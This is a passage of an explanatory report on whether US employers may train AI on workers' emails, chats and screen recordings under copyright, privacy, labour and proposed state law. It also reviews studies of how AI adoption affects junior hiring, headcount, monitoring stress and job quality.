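Under the Copyright Act of 1976, the employer counts as the author of anything an employee writes for her job. When a claims handler drafts a letter refusing a claim, the insurer owns the letter at once, unless both have signed an agreement to the contrary. A freelancer usually keeps her copyright until she signs it over. Copyright protects the wording of the letter but not the method used to reach the decision, so it gives neither side ownership of the handler's way of spotting doubtful claims.

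Clicks and mouse movements probably involve too little creativity for copyright. The insurer controls those logs because it owns the computers, and often also because the handler has signed a contract or handbook granting that control. Under a broader rule in California's Labor Code, everything an employee "acquires by virtue of his employment", apart from pay, belongs to the employer. A contract could forbid the employer to train AI on the records, but few employees are in a position to demand this. Most work "at will", so the employer can generally dismiss someone who refuses to be recorded.

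When the handler leaves, she can take her general skill and experience to a rival, but not trade secrets such as a customer list. That rule doesn't stop the insurer from keeping a copy of her skill in a model.

Privacy law limits how employers collect records. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bans the interception of messages, but it makes exceptions for people who consent and for companies that read messages stored on their own systems. Courts often treat an employee as consenting if she knew about the monitoring and kept using the system. Some states add conditions:

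- New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring.
- California and Washington require the consent of everyone on a private call before anyone records it.
- Illinois requires written consent before a company collects voiceprints or scans of a person's face or hand geometry. This might cover the hand positions that robot developers estimate from video.

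Employees can also have some privacy on a laptop their employer owns. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), New Jersey's highest court ruled that an employee could expect privacy for emails she sent her lawyer from a work laptop through a personal, password-protected account. Meta's software covered Gmail, so it could have captured such messages.

Once an employer has collected the records legally, these laws leave it largely free to train a model on them or sell them. Bankruptcy law has a similar gap. It restricts sales of personal information that would break a company's privacy policy, but only if people provided the information when buying something for personal or household use. This probably explains why the ombudsman in the Spirit Airlines case reviewed only customers' data.

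### A replacement worker or a machine?

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires a unionised private employer to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". If the Ohio handlers had a union, the insurer might have to bargain twice, once over the recording and once over the agent that takes over their work.

The two main precedents support different conclusions about the agent. In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer dismissed the maintenance staff at its plant in Emeryville, California, and hired a contractor to do the same work there for less. The Supreme Court ruled that it should have bargained with the union first. The company had replaced one group of workers with another to save on labour, without changing its business or making a large investment, and the union could have offered savings of its own.

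In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home after a dispute over its fee and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Supreme Court ruled that the company did not have to bargain over that decision. It said an employer must bargain over a decision that changes the scope of the business only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The cleaners could not have settled the dispute, because it was about what the nursing home paid the company.

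The union would compare the insurer's agent to Fibreboard's contractor, because the agent settles the same claims for the same customers and its purpose is to save wages, which the handlers could discuss. The insurer would call the agent a machine. In a separate opinion in *Fibreboard*, Justice Potter Stewart listed investment in labour-saving machinery among the decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", which he thought no employer should have to bargain over. The Court relied on Stewart's reasoning in 1981 but expressly left automation undecided. An agent rented by the month looks less like a capital investment than a new factory line does, which slightly favours the union.

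Even an employer that can make the decision alone must bargain over its effects, such as severance pay, retraining and the order of layoffs. It must do this early enough for the talks to matter. The union can also request information it needs to bargain, which could include what the software records and what the employer plans to build.

### Cameras as a precedent for recording screens

The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act, has ruled on workplace recording for decades. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), a union objected after employees found a hidden camera in a restroom. The Board decided that the company had to bargain over hidden cameras because, like drug tests, they can lead to workers losing their jobs and can affect their privacy. A federal appeals court upheld a similar ruling in 2005 against Anheuser-Busch, which had put hidden cameras where brewery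 workers took breaks.

An employer does not have to bargain over trivial changes. In a 1976 case, the Board let a broadcaster replace handwritten time records with a time clock without bargaining, because staff already had to record their hours. An insurer that already logs every claim might similarly argue that screen recording is a trivial change because it only adds detail.

If the insurer promised, as Meta did, not to use recordings to assess anyone, it would have another argument, because the camera cases depended partly on the risk of discipline. But a manager who has the recordings can break that promise, and a model trained on them might threaten more jobs than a camera does. A union whose employer trains a model on old chats has a weaker case. Staff already knew that the company kept the chats, so the union would have to show that the new use itself changes their working conditions.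 The Board is not known to have ruled on this point.

The duty also requires only bargaining, not agreement. If the two sides negotiate in good faith and reach a deadlock, the insurer can usually impose its final offer. A German works council therefore has considerably more power than an American union without a favourable contract.

### How a union can sign the right away

Many union contracts contain a management-rights clause, which lists the decisions the employer may make alone. If the insurer's contract lets it "introduce new technology and improve methods of work", whether this covers screen recording depends on which legal test applies.

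Under the stricter test, a union gives up its right to bargain only if the contract clearly and unmistakably mentions the subject. A general reference to technology would probably not be enough. Under the other test, called contract coverage, the insurer can act if the clause covers the change, and it plausibly covers recording software. The Board adopted contract coverage in 2019 and returned to the stricter test in December 2024 in *Endurance Environmental Solutions*, a case about a waste company that had put cameras in its trucks. But the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applies contract coverage, and an employer can appeal any Board order there. A union that wants a say over AI training therefore does better to write that into the contract, as Politico's journalists did with new AI tools.

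Airlines come under a separate statute, the Railway Labor Act. An airline that wants to change its contract must leave working conditions as they are during mediation, which can last for months or years. But if it has even an arguable case that the existing contract allows the change, it can usually go ahead while an arbitrator decides. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1989 to a railway that had added drug tests to routine medical examinations. An airline that already monitored its staff's computers could make the same argument about recording their computer use for AI.

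### Workers without a union

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 5.9% of private-sector employees belonged to a union in 2024. Nearly all the others have no union that their employer must bargain with.

Workers still have some protection when they act together. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who join in "concerted activities" to improve their working conditions, with or without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that a company had broken the law by firing seven non-union machinists who walked out of a freezing workshop. In written testimony to a House committee, Steffens says that workers keep the full protection of this and other federal statutes whatever technology their employer uses.

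The petition at Meta probably qualified, because employees jointly objected to how the company recorded them. Meta could have ignored the petition but could not lawfully have punished the employees who signed it. The protection excludes supervisors, and it may not cover someone who complains only on her own behalf. An employer that illegally fires a petitioner normally has to offer her the job back and pay her lost wages, but the Board can't fine the employer.

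### What Washington's bill would ban

The proposed Worker Data Privacy Act would protect workers in Washington whether or not they have a union. State representative Mary Fosse sponsors the bill, partly in response to Google's purchase of Spirit's staff messages. According to *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026), the bill would restrict employers from selling or transferring data collected from workers for AI training. It would in effect bar them from reusing emails and Slack messages to train their own models or another company's. The ban on sales would also cover de-identified records.

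This last point separates the bill from most privacy law, which stops applying once nobody can link a record to a person. Under Fosse's bill, removing the workers' names would make no difference. The bill therefore gives some protection to the skill recorded in the messages, as well as to the workers' privacy.

If the bill passes in this form, it would affect some of the largest AI developers. Amazon and Microsoft are based in Washington, and Meta has large offices there. Running a programme like Meta's keystroke recording on staff in the state would probably be illegal, even if nobody could misuse the data.

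The ban could also stop uses that help workers, such as the assistant in the call-centre study. An employer can't easily promise to train only systems that assist workers, because the same model can also replace them. Less controversial systems also learn from staff records, such as a spam filter that improves when employees mark messages as spam. The bill's definitions would have to separate these uses from the sale of staff records to an AI lab, or employers would have good reason to call the bill too broad.

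### Who would notice a violation

Wilkins does not mention who could enforce the Act. One model is another Washington bill, on electronic monitoring, which would let workers sue an employer that failed to notify them, according to Williams Kastner's *Washington Advances Bills Regulating Employer Use of AI and Electronic Monitoring* (2026). If only a state agency could bring cases, workers would depend on the agency's budget and priorities.

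A right to sue helps only people who know their employer broke the law. An employee can see a camera on her head, but she can't tell from a support bot's replies whether her chats trained it. Sales of records can be just as hard for employees to notice when no court has to approve them. Requiring disclosure of sales and training would make either form of enforcement much more effective.

### The arguments over the bill

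Fosse told the *Seattle Times* that state law lets employers treat workers' emails and Slack messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs", Wilkins reports. Cherika Carter, secretary-treasurer of the Washington State Labor Council, said the law needed "to protect every worker, whether they have a union or not". Spirit's flight attendants won their privacy terms through unions, which most workers in the state could not do.

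EPIC's *Companies are selling worker data to train AI* adds an argument from the privacy group's brief in the Spirit case, which warned that if worker data can be sold, "employers will be encouraged to collect as much data as possible" and keep it indefinitely. At the price Google paid for Spirit's messages, employers have little incentive to collect ordinary chat, but the incentive is stronger for complete records of difficult work.

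Business groups have opposed a related bill, House Bill 1622, which would require government employers to bargain over AI that affects wages or performance evaluations. They and city officials said it would skew relations between employers and unions, according to Spokane Public Radio's *WA Legislature to consider requiring union talks over government use of AI* (2025). That objection is weaker against Fosse's bill, which gives unions no new bargaining rights.

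Employers have better arguments against a ban on training AI with workers' data. They paid for the work, and selling a bankrupt company's archive can help repay its creditors. Washington companies would also be unable to train AI on their own records, while competitors in other states still could. The ban might not save the jobs, since a developer could train an agent on records from Oregon and sell it in Seattle.

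### Two possible court challenges

A company could argue that the ban violates the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing. The Court treated the records as speech and objected that Vermont had singled out one use and one kind of buyer. A law against selling messages for AI training also singles out a use. Washington could reply that its law regulates how employers treat their staff, and that workplace messages contain private remarks, whereas the Vermont law concerned doctors' professional decisions. A ban on an employer's own training might be easier to defend than a ban on sales, because the employer gives no information to anyone else.

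A bankrupt company might also claim that federal law overrides the ban. Federal law requires a company in bankruptcy to follow state law as it manages its property, but courts disagree about how far this applies when the company is selling everything. This question would arise in a sale like Spirit's.

### Prospects in the 2027 session

According to the Washington State Legislature, its regular session opens on 11 January 2027, so neither chamber has voted on the bill as of early December.

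Related bills have been hard to pass. House Bill 1622 passed the House in 2025, mostly with Democratic votes, then stalled in the Senate, where Democrats also had a majority. House Bill 1672 would limit electronic monitoring by private employers and require notice when they collect employees' personal data. It failed to leave the House in 2025, and supporters revived it in 2026, Williams Kastner reports. Washington still had no general privacy law in August 2026, according to GeekWire's *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*. Experts told the site that this leaves legislators with less to build on when they regulate AI. Fosse's bill would have to define worker data, sale and de-identification without a general statute to borrow from.

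The Spirit sale may help the Washington worker data bill, because legislators can point to an actual transaction. House Bill 1672 covers a wider range of practices, including emotion recognition, so more employers have a reason to oppose it.

### California's privacy rights for employees

California's general privacy law, the Consumer Privacy Act, has covered employees more fully since the start of 2023, when an exemption for most employee data expired. Employees of larger companies can ask what personal information their employer holds, have errors corrected, request deletion and opt out of the sale of that information. The employer must tell them what it collects and why, and may not retaliate against anyone who uses these rights.

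A claims handler in Sacramento could therefore stop the insurer she works for from selling messages that identify her. She would have less control if the insurer used them to train its own agent, because that is not a sale and the insurer can refuse to delete data that it uses internally in ways she would reasonably expect. She could argue that nobody expects to train their own substitute, but the insurer could answer that it announced the purpose before it started recording.

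| Use of staff records | California's privacy law | Washington's proposed Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training the employer's own model | Allowed with notice, if the use is necessary and proportionate | In effect banned |
| Selling records that identify staff | Allowed unless the employee opts out | Banned for AI training |
| Selling de-identified records | Outside the law, if the seller and buyer commit not to re-identify anyone | Banned for AI training |

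An opt-out also works poorly for conversations. If one engineer opts out and five colleagues don't, the insurer can delete her messages, but their replies may still show what she said. A ban avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on each worker's choice.

Employees can't sue under the law except over certain data breaches. The state's privacy agency and its attorney general enforce the rest.

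### From "No Robo Bosses" to performers' replicas

California's legislators have concentrated on AI that manages workers. The "No Robo Bosses" bill of 2025 would have stopped companies from relying only on automated systems to discipline or fire people, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. HR Dive reports that he shared its author's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for companies using "even the most innocuous tools", and said the bill failed to address misuse directly. Washington's legislators can expect similar complaints if their bill covers spam filters as well as sales of workers' data to AI labs.

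Employers still had rules to follow after the veto. California had already completed two sets of AI regulations that year, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. One applies discrimination law to automated hiring and other employment decisions. The other, from the privacy agency, requires companies to assess the risks before they sell personal information or use it to train certain systems, including those that make significant decisions about people. This training rule usually wouldn't cover an agent that answers billing questions.

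State senator Jerry McNerney reintroduced the bill in 2026 as SB 947. It would require human oversight of automated firing and discipline and ban systems that use workers' personal information to "predict" what they will do, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). Imitation training adjusts a model to predict a worker's next action, but the bill targets systems that make decisions about workers, so a court would be unlikely to apply that clause to an agent that settles claims. The bill passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10 in late August, McNerney's office reports, and went to Newsom. In early September, unions were urging him to sign protections against workplace AI, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026).

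Other California bills were more relevant to the use of staff records. In June, Marr (2026) reported in *Punching In* that bills on worker surveillance and on tracking job losses from AI had also survived a legislative deadline. A limit on surveillance would reduce the supply of new recordings but might not affect archives employers already hold.

California has one law about copying people to replace their work. Since 2025, it has limited contract clauses that let a company use a digital replica of someone's voice or likeness in place of work she would have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable only if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and neither a lawyer nor a union represented her. The law extends part of what SAG-AFTRA won for film actors to people the union's contracts don't cover. It would protect a voice actor whose employer wanted to generate her next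 recording, but not a claims handler whose employer wanted to copy her judgement.

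## Effects on headcount and job quality

American law leaves most employers free to train AI on staff records and to decide afterwards how many people they still need. Suppose a company that answers customer questions for other firms employs 100 people, and an AI system takes over 30% of their hours. The company then needs 70 people for the same amount of work. If it lowers its prices and demand rises by 20%, it needs 84. In general,

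L = L₀ × (1 − s) × (1 + g)

Here L₀ is the number of staff before the change, L is the number afterwards, s is the share of hours the system takes over, and g is the growth in demand. Headcount returns to its old level only if g = s ÷ (1 − s), which is about 43% in this example.

| Share of hours automated | Staff needed for the same output | Growth in demand that restores 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|
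| 10% | 90 | 11% |
| 30% | 70 | 43% |
| 50% | 50 | 100% |
| 80% | 20 | 400% |

Lower prices alone would rarely increase demand by 43%. If wages make up 60% of the company's costs and the system costs nothing to run, automating 30% of the hours cuts its total costs by 18%. Even if the company passed the whole saving on to its customers, each 1% price cut would have to raise demand by about 2.4% to reach 43%.

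Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) describes three effects that apply here. The displacement effect cuts headcount from 100 to 70, and the productivity effect raises it to 84 as demand grows. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks for people. If checking and updating the system takes 5 hours for every 100 hours of the old work, the company needs 75 people at the old level of demand and 90 after demand grows.

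A company with 100 staff can shrink to 84 without laying anyone off. If 20 people leave each year and it replaces none of them, this takes under ten months. The people it would otherwise have hired lose out, but they don't appear in any count of layoffs.

### Young workers in American payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for effects on headcount in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how easily a language model could automate each task.

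Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The first version of the study reported a 13% gap using a different method. On the current measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

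Older workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of widespread job loss. Companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations, but young people already in those occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs more often than before.

The study also used Anthropic's data on requests to its model Claude, which separates requests to do a task from requests for help with one. In occupations where requests to do a task were one standard deviation more common, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Requests for help showed no such pattern. This fits the distinction between AI that substitutes for workers and AI that assists them, though the data reflect what people ask a general chatbot to do, not what their employers have built.

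Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and three of their own checks explain why:

- Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the estimated difference between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also affect graduates most because it is good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of its real effect.
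- In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap from 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 points, which could be chance, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services.
- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Of the 30-point relative decline since mid-2020, about 13 points only undid that boom.

### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

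The payroll records don't show which employers use AI, because ADP, which supplied them, had removed the firms' identities. The Danish data in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) do show this. The study surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, accounting and software development. It linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours, then used difference-in-differences, as in the call-centre study, to compare chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't.

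Both comparisons gave results close to zero. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no detectable change in earnings.

Early-career employment declined in several of these occupations, as it had in the United States, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Young workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of that decline.

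This is strong evidence against large effects from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but much weaker evidence about the AI agents companies have adopted since, because the data end in December 2024. The method can also miss an effect that users and non-users share. If employers throughout an occupation stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, workplaces with and without chatbots would show the same decline.

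### A coding assistant and junior engineers

The best causal evidence from 2026 is about GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 companies that already stored their code on GitHub. Raymond co-wrote the call-centre study, and Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

Large companies review their GitHub contracts on a fixed schedule. Their lawyers, security staff and buyers all take part, so a review is a convenient time to buy a new product. The companies had agreed on their review dates before Copilot went on sale in January 2023, so those with early dates tended to get Copilot sooner for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

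A year after their review, companies were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for a review, and they were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Departures did not detectably rise. A general hiring freeze is unlikely to explain the lower hiring, because reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on hiring and companies did not hire fewer accountants after a review.

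Only some companies bought Copilot because of a review, so the effect on those companies must have been larger than 7.6%. Raymond and Dillon divide the fall in hiring by the rise in adoption and get a 29% reduction in quarterly technical hiring. This figure is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%.

Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40% at the companies that adopted AI because of a review, with the decline concentrated among juniors who mainly write code. These companies hired as many experienced engineers as before, but those engineers had about 1.3 more years of experience.

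Novices gained most from the assistant in the call-centre study, so it may seem odd that a similar tool reduced demand for them. Raymond and Dillon use a simple equation that helps explain this:

Lⱼ = mⱼ × T ÷ aⱼ

Lⱼ is the number of people a company needs in group j, such as juniors. T is the total amount of work, mⱼ is the share of it that the company gives to the group, and aⱼ is how much work one person in the group does.

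In the example of 100 staff, T rises by 20% and a rises by 43%, because 70 people now do the work of 100. That leaves 84 jobs. Suppose 40 of the original staff were juniors who did 40% of the work. With the system, seniors finish small tasks themselves instead of passing them on, and the juniors' share of the work falls to 30%. The company then needs about 25 juniors and 59 seniors. Juniors lose 15 of the 16 jobs cut, even though the system raised everyone's productivity equally.

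### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because some count hires and others count total headcount. The average company in Raymond and Dillon's sample had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. Hiring 7.6% fewer for a year means 16 fewer people, or 2% of the technical staff, which most headcount studies could not detect. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports no large-scale contraction in headcount at big American companies up to 2025, but junior hiring could still have fallen sharply.

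Companies that adopt AI early also differ from other companies. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, early adopters had hired faster in 2021 and slowed their hiring more sharply in 2022. A simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters, before and after the release of ChatGPT, therefore shows a 10.1% relative fall in technical hiring but a 6.7% relative rise in technical headcount, and could be used to argue either that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them.

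Hiring of technical workers began to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot went on sale, as interest rates rose. Even companies that never adopted Copilot cut their monthly hiring rate from 2.7% of technical staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that wider trends account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022. Researchers who compare occupations could mistakenly attribute the whole drop to AI. But the slump in technology can't fully explain the payroll results, because they barely change when computer occupations are excluded.

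*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in summer 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that for the new graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. These findings can both be true, because a graduate who wanted an office job but works in a shop is employed but earns less. The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors.

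U.S. white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other sectors have added 4.4 million jobs, according to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). They cite a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that puts white-collar employment 1.5 million below its 2005 to 2019 trend. The report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

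There is good evidence that companies are hiring fewer young people for white-collar work exposed to AI. AI probably caused some of the decline, at least among large employers of programmers, but nobody has reliably estimated how much it contributed across the economy.

### Layoffs that companies credit to AI

Goldman Sachs counted about 1,200 layoffs in October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, and 208,000 since May 2023, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Even if AI caused all of these layoffs, they would equal less than a third of the net fall in white-collar employment over roughly the same period.

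Such counts depend on the reasons companies give, and investors may prefer to hear about new technology rather than weak sales or overhiring. A company may also have AI products to promote, as Salesforce did. And if a company cuts jobs to help pay for AI infrastructure, as Meta may have done, AI is a reason for the layoffs without doing any of the laid-off workers' tasks.

The counts can also be too low, since they leave out unfilled vacancies and cuts in outsourced work like Klarna's.

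Official records avoid some of these problems. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses claims for unemployment insurance, which people file whether or not their employer mentions AI. Related work by the same group, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated Californians in jobs exposed to AI. But researchers still have to infer whether AI caused the job losses recorded in these claims.

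Establishing why headcount changed at one company requires knowing how many hours of work the AI system took over and when, and whether demand or outsourcing changed at the same time. Commonwealth Bank's union asked for this kind of evidence and got none.

### Models built from a company's own records

None of these studies isolates the effects of AI that a company built from its own staff's records. The American payroll study measures how exposed an occupation is to language models. The Danish survey asked whether employers provided their own chatbots, but not whether these were trained on staff messages or calls. Copilot later included models tailored to particular customers, but Raymond and Dillon do not report separate results for them.

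Staff-trained models could affect employment quite differently from general AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formally taught knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. This suggests that general AI has mostly replaced skills that people can learn from books, while practical experience has kept its value. A company records its best workers to copy their experience, so a good staff-trained model might threaten the jobs of experienced workers, whom general AI has so far mostly not displaced.

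Raymond and Dillon found that after adopting Copilot, companies hired about 13% fewer experienced software engineers from outside but filled as many of these jobs from within as before. Knowledge of the company's own systems seems to have become more valuable relative to general skill. If a model could learn that knowledge from old tickets and chats, existing employees might lose this advantage.

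A study that could test this would have to compare companies using a model trained on staff records with companies using an equally capable general model. Comparing the first group with companies that use no AI would mix up the effect of the records with the effect of AI. The study would also need:

- a record of which workers' data went into each model, and when the company began using it;
- a reason for the timing that has nothing to do with hiring plans, such as GitHub's contract dates or a random draw;
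- hires, departures and pay for each role, along with the hours that outside contractors work;
- the amount of work completed, to separate automation from changes in demand.

Companies treat most of this as confidential, and a study would also need a very large sample. Raymond and Dillon had more than 5,000 companies, and the 7.6% fall in hiring they found was only just statistically significant. The difference between two kinds of AI could easily be half that size, and detecting it with the same design would require about four times as many companies, or more than 20,000.

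A single company could run a cheaper experiment by giving half of its support teams a model trained on past chats and the other half a general model with the same manuals, then comparing how many hours each team needs to solve a problem. This would measure how much work training on the chats saves, but not the effect on jobs, because companies usually set hiring plans for a whole department.

Even a perfect study of employers would miss some of the people affected, such as schedulers at other airlines who might lose work to an agent trained on Spirit's messages.

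### Recording and stress

Employers have monitored staff electronically for decades, so there is more research on its effects than on those of AI training. Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, combined 94 samples totaling more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but found that it increases stress whatever form it takes. Workers had better attitudes when their employer monitored them openly and less invasively.

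These studies concern monitoring meant to track performance. Recording people only to train a model might bother them less, since nobody is supposed to judge them by the recordings. But workers can't easily check how the recordings are used, and Egolab also offered factories efficiency reports based on its footage. Being recorded for AI gives workers a new reason to worry, because doing the job well may help to automate it. Nobody appears to have measured how much stress this adds.

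The findings also weaken the argument that recording staff to train AI has the side benefit of improving their performance. Without that benefit, the value of the training data alone would have to outweigh the stress.

### Where the saved time goes

In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Almost 98% said chatbots had not affected their earnings. Most users therefore seem to have done more work for the same pay, though they may have overestimated how much time they saved. Their jobs did not necessarily get worse, since users whose employers encouraged chatbots reported greater job satisfaction.

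A report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak found that people who use AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than people who don't, according to Wilkins. People with heavy workloads have more reason to try AI, so this comparison doesn't show that AI lengthens the working day. The Danish records show no change in paid hours, but they wouldn't include unpaid evening work.

Work can also become more tiring without becoming longer. Suppose a support team gets 100 chats, of which 50 are simple and take 4 minutes each, and 50 are hard and take 16. A bot then takes over 40 of the simple ones:

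| | Before the bot | After the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Chats that staff handle | 100 | 60 |
| Share of these that are hard | 50% | 83% |
| Average time per chat | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Total staff time | 1,000 minutes | 840 minutes |

The simple chats had given staff a break between difficult ones, and most of those breaks are gone. A manager who still expects each chat to take 10 minutes will conclude that the staff have become slower. Cutting the team by 40% because the bot handles 40% of the chats would leave it badly understaffed, since the bot saved only 16% of the staff's working time.

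### From doing the work to checking it

Chatbots had created new tasks for about 8% of the Danish users whose employers gave them no support, and for about 17% of those whose employers did support them. About 35% of the new AI-related work was reviewing output or making sure that AI use complied with rules and ethical standards. People who had never used a chatbot also had some of this work. Among teachers in that group, one in ten reported extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with students' use of it.

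These tasks are an example of the reinstatement effect, but they may replace the more satisfying part of a job with a duller one. A support worker who once solved problems might spend the day approving a system's replies. If she reads 200 replies and 2% are wrong, she has to find the 4 wrong ones. A faster pace saves the company more money but makes mistakes harder to catch. How bad the job is depends partly on whether she has enough time to check properly and whether her manager blames her for errors she misses.

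A worker who supervises an AI agent may have to take over when a customer is already angry. Alibaba's trial of an AI agent suggests that a company can improve this work by letting staff decide when to intervene.

Someone who checks an AI system's work must know how to do that work. Many people learn by spending their first years on the routine tasks that companies now give to AI. According to the report that Irwin and Brown describe, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while the share across the broader economy hardly changed. A company that stops hiring juniors saves their wages immediately and can recruit experienced people from elsewhere for a few years. If its competitors do the same, fewer people will gain the experience needed to replace those who retire.

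## The case for and against using staff data to build substitutes

Whether it is fair to build a substitute for staff from their records depends partly on whether they could refuse, whether they were paid for the records, and whether they lost work as a result. The best-documented cases differ on all three points, and companies have kept much of the relevant information private.

| Case | Records | Who could refuse | Who got paid for them | What developers built | What happened to jobs |
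|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company in the call-centre study | Support chats | Unknown | Unknown | Assistant that suggests replies | Unknown |
| Commonwealth Bank | Staff's scripts and tests; use of chats unknown | Unknown | No known extra pay | Messaging chatbot | Bank announced 45 cuts, linked to a separate phone bot, then reversed them |
| Klarna | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Assistant doing the work of 853 agents | Less work for outsourced agents; job losses unknown |
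| Meta | Keystrokes, clicks, screens | Nobody at first; later, short pauses and exemptions on request | No known extra pay | Unknown | About 8,000 layoffs, no known link to the recordings |
| Spirit Airlines | Emails, chats, files, timesheets | No individual; unions got some files left out | Spirit and its lenders, not staff | Nothing reported yet | Jobs ended before the sale |
| Two garment companies near Delhi | Head-camera video | Disputed | Workers got a carton of mango drink | Unknown | No known replacements |
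| Film actors under the union contract | Scans and performances | Actors, who might lose the part | Actors, for most uses of a replica but not for training | Digital replicas | Unknown |

None of these cases documents every step from a worker's records to a system that took her job, so the objections are mostly about what employers may do next. The defence has a similar gap, because the best evidence of benefits comes from AI that helps workers rather than replacing them.

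### Wages that came before the new use

An employer's simplest defence is that it has already paid for the work. A support worker gets her wage whether or not her chats turn out to be useful for training a model. Companies also routinely reuse old work. An engineer who wrote a manual in 2010 gets no extra money when new recruits learn from it in 2026.

The usual reply is that the wage was set before anyone foresaw this use. Cullen and colleagues point out that the copyright rule that gives employers ownership of their staff's work was designed for products such as reports, when records of how people worked had little value and were hard to collect. Reusing the manual also probably doesn't reduce what the engineer can earn, whereas a substitute might. In the earlier invented example, a system trained on an experienced worker's chats lowers her pay from $50 to $20 an hour. If she had foreseen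 a one-in-five chance of that, she would have needed about $6 an hour more beforehand to be no worse off on average, assuming equal periods before and after.

This reply gets weaker with time, since people who join a company that openly trains AI on its chats can take that into account. But that knowledge raises their pay only if they can bargain for it. Cullen and colleagues cite an OECD survey in which 75% of American firms said they collected data on workers through monitoring, and 90% of those said workers could not opt out.

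Workers who know in advance that their work will train AI may still be unable to negotiate higher pay. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 American data workers, who are hired to train AI through tasks such as rating its output. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. The survey comes from a union and an advocacy group and may have attracted dissatisfied workers. Still, both sides knew the purpose of the work when they agreed on the wage, so ignorance of it can't explain the low pay. Weak bargaining power is a more likely explanation.

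### Small gains for many, large losses for a few

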